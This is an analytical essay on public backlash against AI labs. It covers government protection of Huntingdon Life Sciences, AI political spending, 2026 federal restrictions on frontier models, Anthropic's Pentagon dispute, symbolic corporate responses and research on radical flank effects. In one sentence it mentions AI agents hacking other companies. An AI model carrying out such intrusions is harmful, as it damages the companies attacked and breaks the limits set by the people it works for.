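A county can refuse a data centre, but a national government can shield the company that wants it or restrict the company's models. Backlash could therefore bring labs and governments together in two opposite ways. A lab might seek protection from the public through government contracts, policing or favourable laws. Or voters might push politicians to control the labs by testing, delaying or banning their products.

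### Huntingdon Life Sciences

The clearest case of protection is Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. In 1997 a television programme showed its staff hitting beagles, and customers cancelled orders. Three activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in November 1999 to close the company down.

Greg Avery, one of SHAC's founders, thought the laboratory was too remote for protests there to do much damage, so SHAC targeted the company's shareholders, banks, suppliers and customers. Some of this was lawful protest, but supporters also burned employees' cars and sent hoax bombs. Attackers beat the managing director, Brian Cass, with a pickaxe handle outside his home.

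Huntingdon's shares fell from a high of 27.75 pence in early 2000 to a low of 1.75 pence a year later, according to Life Sciences Research's *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report of its later American parent. The Royal Bank of Scotland dropped the company and no other leading British bank would replace it, according to PharmaTimes' *CEO Baker puts in offer for Life Sciences Research*. The firms that handled London trading in its shares also withdrew. Huntingdon had lost a lot of money after the 1997 scandal, so the campaign was not the only cause of its weakness.

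The government then provided the banking services that the private sector would not. In July 2001 the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that her department was running banking facilities for Huntingdon. According to her answer in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the department gave no overdraft and charged the company for the direct costs. Hewitt said the government did not intend to become a "supplier of last resort" for companies in temporary difficulty. In another answer in Hansard (2001), a Treasury minister added that the department was using its own accounts at the Bank of England and that Huntingdon was not the bank's customer.

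By December 2002 the department was insuring Huntingdon too. According to Hansard (2002), Hewitt justified this by citing the criminal intimidation of the company's staff and business partners, and the damage to British medical research if such companies failed. Walgate reported in *Animal rights versus commercial freedom* that the government also gave Cambridgeshire's police an extra £1 million to deal with the protests.

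Huntingdon meanwhile moved its legal seat to the United States. Private investors set up Life Sciences Research in Maryland, and it took over Huntingdon between October 2001 and March 2002. The new parent called the United States "a more hospitable corporate environment". Moran reported for the trade publication BioWorld that Cass wanted more privacy for shareholders. The laboratories stayed where they were, and at the end of 2001 the company employed 1,161 people in Britain, 68 more than a year earlier, and 216 in the United States.

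The move did not end the pressure on investors. According to Pincock, in *Animal extremists get company delisted?*, Cass was at the New York Stock Exchange in September 2005 waiting for the parent company's first day of trading, but the exchange postponed the listing.

New laws did more. The British *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* made it an offence to commit or threaten a crime, or certain civil wrongs, in order to make somebody drop a contract with an animal research organisation. The maximum sentence is five years. A related offence covers intimidating the organisation's suppliers, their suppliers, and employees' friends.

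Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act the following year. UPI (2006) reported that the biomedical industry was pushing for it. Supporters said that existing law protected laboratories and farms but left a gap in protection for the banks and other businesses that dealt with them (Congressional Record, 2006). The act does not count losses from a lawful boycott as economic damage, and it leaves peaceful picketing legal.

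The 2007 arrests led to prison sentences for SHAC's leaders. The group ended its campaign in 2014, blaming an "onslaught of government repression", according to The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon*. Huntingdon was still in business, and its latest accounts showed a small profit on sales of £73 million.

Huntingdon's survival shows that a government can cheaply replace services that frightened businesses withdraw, if it thinks the company matters. An American investment group also helped save Huntingdon by refinancing its bank debt in January 2001, six months before Hewitt's statement. The Staffordshire guinea pig breeders gave up in the same period despite state protection. Huntingdon also remained under strict control, with about 18 Home Office inspections a year.

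The Huntingdon case is weak evidence about lawful mass opposition. Avery told an interviewer that SHAC had a hard core of about ten campaigners, and ministers justified helping Huntingdon by pointing to campaigners' crimes. Far more people dislike AI, and a minister who helped a lab defy them could lose their votes. But if a few people attacked a lab's staff or suppliers, British ministers could respond much as they did for Huntingdon. The 2005 act lets them extend its offences to protect other kinds of organisation that suffer a similar series of attacks.

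### Political spending

AI companies and their investors have sought friendlier laws by spending on elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of that year from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS. Super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend another $65 million, mostly on state politics, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

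A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and has Anthropic's backing. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit that opposes a federal freeze on state AI laws unless there are adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic's donations came on the condition that the non-profit not spend them on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

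The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

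As anger over data centres and jobs grew, the networks became less willing to fight in public. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had probably realised how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future's affiliates still put $4.8 million into a close Senate race in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called their candidate "Data Center Darline" and won. The same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

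The networks' earlier record looked much better. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such a count can mislead because super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries won races their candidates were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

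The documented motive for this spending was mainly commercial. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told reporters that it was "very difficult" to protect people and encourage innovation state by state. National rules would also save the network's donors the cost of complying with many different state laws, and could replace the strictest of them. Anthropic gives safety as its reason, though a rule that binds every lab would also stop less careful rivals from undercutting it. Public anger made it harder to gain political protection through spending, though it did not create these networks.

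### Overriding state laws

Leading the Future's main aim is preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

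The House draft bill of June 2026 would both protect labs and regulate them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it. The bill would suspend state laws for three years, and in return OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year.

Trade unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The labs would have escaped state rules immediately, while the value of the audits would have depended on who conducted them and what happened after a bad result.

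Public pressure more clearly affects the demand for control. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that by September, members of Congress from a wider range of positions were willing to regulate AI development, though new laws could still take a long time. Some lab leaders were also asking for federal rules, so a vote for regulation was not always a vote against the companies.

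### The federal government holds back models

The Trump administration began to restrict frontier models in June 2026, before Congress had agreed on anything. This was a sharp change from its first day in office, when it cancelled a Biden-era requirement for labs to give the government their safety test results.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme to let labs give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before wider release. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's best models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic disputed the decision but took both models offline.

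On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, only to customers whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI suggested names and officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). After technical tests and talks with the company, the White House cleared a general release for 9 July. Officials had eased the restrictions on Anthropic about a week before that, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

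The documented motive for all three actions was national security. Officials feared that criminals or hostile states would use the models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Roytburg and Nolan did not report that protests or polls had influenced the officials, and neither did Holmberg. Public distrust may have made the restrictions easier to defend, but the administration would probably have acted anyway once it saw what Mythos could do.

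OpenAI agreed partly for commercial reasons. It called the limited release "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and said the process should not become permanent. Anthropic's experience earlier in the month had shown what could happen when the government did not trust a company to restrict itself.

The episode is good evidence that a government can make a lab more careful. OpenAI's own tests had placed Sol below the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework, so officials asked for more caution than its rules required. But the delay lasted only 13 days and did not stop OpenAI from training its next model.

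### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Four months earlier, the same administration had tried to make Anthropic remove limits on its models. Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract from the summer of 2025. It refused to allow the models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful use" by 5:01 p.m. that Friday. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth might use a Korean War-era law to compel it, or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label usually given to companies tied to hostile governments. The Pentagon said that judging legality was its responsibility. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic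 employee, argued that hardly any federal law covers military AI, so "lawful" would rule out very little. Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the classified networks. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics thought the published wording let the Pentagon do anything the law allowed.

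Many ChatGPT users were angry. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American users removed the app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT soon said that more than 1.5 million people had joined, a figure that included people who had only signed up on the campaign's website or shared its messages.

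OpenAI had just reported about 900 million weekly users, so even if all 1.5 million people had left, it would have lost about one user in 600. Paying subscribers matter more to its income, but the organisers could not show how many had cancelled. App removals also started from a low level, which makes a large percentage increase easier to reach.

OpenAI nevertheless changed the contract within days. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new terms, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI kept the contract, and the word "intentionally" left room for surveillance that officials could describe as incidental.

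The boycott probably wasn't the only reason. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI would have struggled to tell them it could not get similar terms. In Luders's framework, OpenAI gave up little with the new wording, while a long dispute with its own engineers could have harmed it badly.

Closeness to government can therefore provoke backlash, but it doesn't always. Anthropic had worked on classified networks for months without a comparable boycott, and many people who left ChatGPT moved to Claude. They seem to have objected mainly to surveillance and autonomous weapons, to this particular administration, and to a company that appeared to profit from a rival's punishment. A missile defence contract under a more popular government might have drawn little attention.

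In the earlier invented example, aligning with the government had a fixed cost of $150 million. The boycott suggests that the real cost depends on what the government asks for and how much the public trusts it. A lab that turned to an unpopular government for protection could make its critics angrier. Not aligning with the government is also risky. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

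### Testing or a military race

People who welcome state involvement think only a government can make every lab slow down together. It can demand tests, punish a company that skips them, and use intelligence about foreign attackers that no lab has. Public pressure has helped push governments into agreements that companies could never have made, such as the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. Supporters of state involvement see the June restrictions as clumsy but useful practice for a proper system of testing before release.

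Critics accept that the government has this power but doubt that it will use the power for safety. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that the United States now had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules or transparency. Under such a system, a company that loses market access may have no way to appeal, and officials can reward friends and punish opponents. The June action against Anthropic came less than four months after its dispute with the Pentagon. The stated reason was security, and nothing published proves retaliation, but retaliation is hard to rule out without public criteria.

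Military involvement could also make labs more secretive. Journalists, regulators and most of a lab's own staff can't easily see work on classified networks. If Kokotajlo is right that a lab would tell the White House about AGI early, officials could help the lab hide it. They might also want the next model sooner, for fear that China would build it first.

The administration's actions in 2026 support the critics more than the optimists. In February the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI, and in June the Commerce Department wanted to restrict other people's use more. Both positions make sense for a government that wants the strongest models and wants to keep them from its enemies, but neither suggests that the government is very concerned about a lab losing control of a model. The tests before GPT-5.6's release were still useful, because a model that is good at attacking software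 is dangerous whoever owns it.

The effect of public pressure depends largely on whether it produces laws or private arrangements. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance. A law would also bind the officials who enforce it, whereas a lab that depends on a contract or an export licence has to keep the current administration happy.

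## The view that labs change their words more than their conduct

A lab can sometimes shield itself from critics without government help. It can publish principles, set up a fund or appoint an advisory council while it goes on training and releasing models as before. People who expect this kind of symbolic response can point to research on boycotts and to promises that AI companies made and later withdrew.

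### What boycotted companies publish

A boycott often threatens a company's image more than its sales. When the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called for a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna, its director wanted to make a wholesome brand notorious for killing dolphins. A company can try to repair its image by publicizing good news about itself, without discussing the complaint.

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, tested whether companies do this. They examined 221 activist boycotts of listed American companies from 1990 to 2005, each reported in a national newspaper. They counted each company's press releases about good works, such as disaster relief or support for schools, in the six months before the boycott and the six months after. The average rose about 40%, from 2.42 to 3.37. Among 221 comparison companies with similar reputations and earlier publicity,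 it fell slightly.

None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott. They were no more likely than the earlier ones to involve a donation, and the donations were no larger. Companies issued about 12% more of these releases for each extra newspaper article about the boycott.

McDonnell and King's study is good evidence that companies answer attacks on their image with publicity. It does not show that the companies refused the boycotters' demands, because McDonnell and King counted press releases, not concessions. Heinz, for example, gave in and switched to "dolphin-safe" tuna in 1990.

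### How a gesture can bind a company later

Gestures a company makes for show may also constrain it later. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. About 22% of the boycotts in the study ended in a concession. Companies that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues were more likely to start publishing a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject.

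McDonnell and colleagues then looked at how companies treated later shareholder proposals. A company could agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the regulator for permission to exclude it. After adopting a report or committee, companies became more receptive than similar companies that had not, and the difference lasted for up to four years. The researchers think this is because a report gives critics information to use and a committee makes particular directors answerable.

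Their example is Nike, whose director of compliance summed up the company's early attitude to complaints about sweatshops as "Hey, we don't own the factories." After protests at more than 40 universities, Nike audited its suppliers' factories over 600 times in five years. In 2001 it introduced a social responsibility report and a board committee.

However, the companies' greater receptiveness did not clearly lead to better behaviour. Outside ratings of their social performance improved no more than the comparison group's, and the researchers left open whether the changes reduced injustice or inequality.

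Frontier labs already publish safety frameworks, and some have board committees on safety. If the same process works at these labs, employees and shareholders can use the frameworks and committees to hold a lab to its stated commitments. The process would be weaker where a lab can rewrite its framework as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies and public bodies respond when people challenge their AI systems. It covers 43 cases, ranging from exam grading to data centres. The researchers selected them from 87 possible cases found in a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and news reports. They kept cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new patterns.

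The organisations resisted in six main ways:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements |
| Deny or play down harm | The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of a report to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict complaints | Clearview AI, based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
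| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Withhold information | Idaho called the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine and continued the disputed monitoring of workers |

Only the last of these resembles a symbolic response. Pi and colleagues recorded it in about six cases, compared with about 20 in which the organisation defended its system. Companies under pressure may therefore defend their systems more often than they make soothing promises.

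The researchers do not give an overall success rate, but in their list of outcomes, 30 of the 43 disputes changed an AI system or a policy. In 16 of these, the organisation abandoned the system or project. Seven of the 30 were still partly unresolved. In Idaho, a 2017 settlement required the state to replace its formula, but the state had not fully done so by 2026.

The 30 successes are not a fair measure of how often opposition works, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases, and one of their sources was a study of systems that institutions had already discontinued. The organisations that changed quickly also tended to have an easy alternative. For instance, Stanford's hospital stopped using an algorithm that had put few of its junior doctors in the first group for COVID-19 vaccines, and had people make the decisions instead.

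Two of the cases resemble a campaign to slow frontier labs. One is the 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic. The other is a 2023 open letter that asked all labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither changed a system or policy. Pi and colleagues say the letter failed because the harms had not yet happened and because the demand threatened the industry's whole commercial direction.

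In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated files to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied. It helped that the authors could point to a past harm and that a court could enforce the result. But the judge had already ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, so the company could continue training and only had to change how it obtained some of its data.

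### Google and weapons

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons did change its conduct for a time. In June 2018, days after telling staff it would not renew its Project Maven contract, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. The company gave up business by leaving Maven, which emails obtained by journalists suggested could grow to $250 million a year.

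The protest at Google led the Pentagon to find other suppliers for the project. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the project's central software. The Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion the next year.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the ban from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also counts Anthropic among the companies that once barred military uses and later sought defence work.

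The employees who had won the ban had also lost influence. In 2021 Google signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its terms prevent Google from withdrawing its services, according to Pi and colleagues. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against the contract. A company that expects opposition can therefore write contracts that would make giving in later very expensive.

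Google kept its ban for more than six years. But the ban covered a market that was small for Google when it made the promise, and Google dropped it once military AI had become a much larger business that rivals were competing for.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause alone. TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that it cited competition and the lack of federal regulation. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes the company's argument that the world could become less safe if it paused while "less careful actors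 plowed ahead". The new policy promised regular risk reports, and Anthropic said it would still delay development if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument has some force, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The cost of keeping the promise had changed much more since then. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

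The earlier policy had affected Anthropic's conduct, leading the company to strengthen its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the week it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic also refused to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and lost its federal business as a result. It was willing to lose one large customer over a specific limit, but it no longer promised to risk its position in the whole market.

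On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the centre said that Anthropic had warned of the dangers of AI that improves itself while promoting its work on such AI to investors, had weakened its promise to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The lobbying charge is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $20 million gift to a group that supports stricter rules, though a company can support regulation in general and still oppose particular bills.

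The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. They agreed that Anthropic's words did not match its conduct, but many of them would disagree about what it should do. The statement contains no specific request, such as one to restore the promise to pause.

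It is also too early to tell whether the statement hurt the company. By the time it appeared, investors had ordered almost seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, 凤凰网 reported. The shares rose the next day.

The signatories accepted that Anthropic's rivals were also racing to build self-improving AI, but they singled out Anthropic because it presented itself as the safe company. This fits *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015), which found that companies that cultivate a responsible image are more likely to face boycotts, probably because people notice their lapses more. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists most often target the companies that have been most or least receptive to them in the past. A lab could conclude that the best way to avoid being targeted is to promise very little.

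### When labs do not even change their words

In the spring of 2026 the labs seemed to be making little effort to win people over. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported in April that public scepticism had not changed what their chief executives said. Dario Amodei was still warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis". Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation, thought Google and Microsoft communicated better than the newer labs.

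A company mainly concerned with its popularity would probably have dropped such warnings. Amodei may simply believe them. They also advertise the technology's power to investors and business customers, who supply much more of a lab's money than people who dislike AI. Axios suggested that the labs might regret this approach after going public, when they would need to turn those people into customers.

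The labs did respond to the public to some extent. They had already promised to pay for the power their data centres needed, which addressed a complaint that could stop construction. By September some were also proposing to slow AI development, but it is less clear that consumer opinion prompted those proposals, because AI agents had hacked other companies that summer.

### Telling conduct from words

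The amount a lab spends on a promise is one sign of how serious the lab is, if it would not have spent the money anyway. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equalled about a third of its 2025 revenue, whereas paying for a data centre's electricity adds roughly 1% a year to the cost of the building and its chips. Even a large sum is weak evidence if it buys something the lab wanted, such as better security for models that rivals might steal.

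A release that a lab gives up or delays is better evidence of changed conduct, as long as the lab had planned the release and also limits its own use of the model. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" meets neither condition.

Outsiders also need a way to check what labs do. The Future of Life Institute grades labs on safety and gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in the summer of 2026. These grades rely largely on what companies choose to disclose, so they cannot reveal a secret training run. An inspector with access to a lab's computing records could, in principle, check whether a promised pause had happened.

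A promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt the lab. Google ended its ban on weapons by changing its own principles, and no customer or regulator could penalize it for doing so. A court-supervised settlement, by contrast, required Anthropic to certify that it had destroyed the pirated books. Court supervision can still work slowly. In 2025, a judge held Idaho's health department in contempt for failing to carry out a settlement it had signed eight years earlier.

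California's AI safety law gives labs' promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

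## Whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones

A lab that wants to show it listens to critics could refuse to speak to people who blockade its offices and instead invite a more polite organisation to review its safety tests. Researchers call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank. The flank has a positive effect if moderate groups gain support, money or concessions because of it, and a negative effect if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

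A group can be radical in its demands, its tactics or both. Stop AI wants companies never to build AGI, which goes further than the temporary pause PauseAI wants, but either group could make its demand in a letter. Blocking an office door is disruptive but nonviolent, while setting fire to someone's house is violent whatever the attacker wants.

### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea of radical flank effects in the 1980s by studying donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Donations to moderate groups such as the National Urban League rose steeply in the 1960s, as other activists became more confrontational and riots broke out in American cities. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites Haines's work as evidence that radicals can win support for moderates by making them look reasonable.

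The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Moderate groups were also winning court cases and new laws in those years, which would have attracted donors anyway. Causation can also run the other way. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already getting most of the attention.

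### Experiments with invented groups

To get round this problem, Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about a group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied. Then they all read the same description of a moderate group.

In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, covered streets in animal blood and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate change experiment, the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels within either 15 years or one year. It either held marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

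Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments. Participants saw the moderates as less extreme by comparison and identified with them more. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates, even though they greatly reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands lowered support for that group by about two points, and radical tactics lowered it by about one. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders judge a movement more by what its members do than by its mission statement. However, the radical groups in the experiments combined disruption with property damage or violence, so the results cannot show whether a peaceful blockade alone would help moderates.

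In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) varied whether protest groups were violent and kept their demands the same. 485 people in Britain read about students protesting against a university's cuts to environmentally friendly catering, and 455 Americans read about a local campaign against fracking. Each person read about two peaceful groups, two violent groups, or a larger peaceful group and a smaller violent one.

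The table shows how much participants supported the same moderate group in each case. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the usual spread of answers. The climate experiment's scores look much higher because it used a scale up to 100.

| Experiment | Support beside a peaceful group | Support beside a radical group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
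| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, British catering | 3.36 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, American fracking | 3.56 | 3.83 | 0.16 (could be chance) |

An effect of 0.14 is small. If we picked one person at random from each version of the experiment, the one who had read about radicals would be the stronger supporter of the moderates about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the radicals made no difference. With an effect of 0.50, the figure would be about 64.

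In the American fracking study, the clearer result was that the violent group lost support when participants read about it alongside a peaceful one. Even in the British study, moderates gained support only if they stayed peaceful. When both groups were violent, support for the larger group fell to 2.57.

The experiment's design may have exaggerated the benefit to moderates. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. Outside the study, people may hear about a violent protest one month and a peaceful one the next, and remember only that both were about the climate. A movement's opponents can add to the confusion by calling all its members extremists.

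### The motorway protests

Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas licences, spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more.

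The survey is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads about the radicals, so those who do should otherwise resemble those who don't. Everyone in the survey lived through the same two weeks, when a United Nations climate summit was also in the news. People who were becoming more interested in the climate for other reasons may have noticed both organisations. The survey's advantage is that its participants had seen a real protest through real press coverage, much of it hostile.

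Some of the researchers work for Social Change Lab, which has an interest in the answer. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors. That fund also gave money to Just Stop Oil.

More recent studies suggest that flank effects are real but fragile. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, support for the moderate Fridays for Future soon rose in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, but fell in comments on right-leaning sites. Neither change lasted. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but the split matters to AI campaigners, who have so far drawn support from both parties.

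Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian students and 511 British adults about peaceful and extreme climate protests. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme tactics made people dislike the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider movement.

### Attention and support

Radical groups usually accept unpopularity in exchange for attention. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff named this trade-off the "activist's dilemma" in 2020. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of their paper, reports three experiments on protests about animal rights, racism and Donald Trump. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property attract publicity, but in all three experiments they reduced support for the cause because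 people identified less with the protesters.

This seems to contradict Simpson and colleagues, who found no loss of support for the wider cause. Part of the explanation may be that people who read about only one group judge the cause by that group, but if they also read about a moderate one, they can sympathize with that group instead.

Attention can help when few people know about an issue. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, was unpopular, but Social Change Lab, based on its research, credits the group with making home insulation a much more prominent issue. Transformer reported that moderate groups then won policy changes. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found more mixed effects in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. Just Stop Oil's protests helped force politicians to take a public position on new oil and gas licences,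 and they did not turn people against the government's climate target. But they did little to make the public more aware of climate change, and their effect on support for the movement was unclear.

Disruption can also lead governments to restrict protest, as several countries did in response to climate activism. Gunderson and Charles, cited by Berglund and colleagues, argue that destroying property reduces support for climate policy and makes such restrictions easier to introduce.

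Evidence from real events is less favourable to violence. Dasch and colleagues cite research by Omar Wasow that found violent protests in the 1960s shifted public discussion from civil rights to social control and moved some white voters to the Republicans. They also cite studies finding that Green parties lost votes near sites of environmental sabotage and that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for a movement against spending cuts.

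In 2015 Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass non-violent campaigns around the world with and without armed groups fighting for the same cause. Armed groups had no clear direct effect on whether the campaigns succeeded, but they may have harmed them indirectly, because fewer people joined campaigns that had armed groups alongside them. Most of these campaigns aimed to bring down a government or end an occupation, so the comparison with AI is distant. The effect on participation is still relevant to a movement that has trouble drawing large crowds to its protests.

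### When a company bargains with moderates

Almost all of this research measures public opinion, but a company may care about something else. David Baron distinguishes between confrontational activists, who threaten to harm a company unless it changes, and cooperative activists, who offer expertise to help it change. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, used a mathematical model and an online experiment to study what happens when a company faces both.

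In the experiment, the more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more companies offered to work with the cooperative one. They did so partly to avoid becoming a target. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a campaign would cost a company $100 million, and an agreement with a moderate group would cut the chance of that campaign from 80% to 30%. The company should then pay up to $50 million for the agreement, plus whatever the moderates' help is worth in itself. If the radicals would campaign anyway, the agreement offers no protection, and the company should pay only for the moderates' help.

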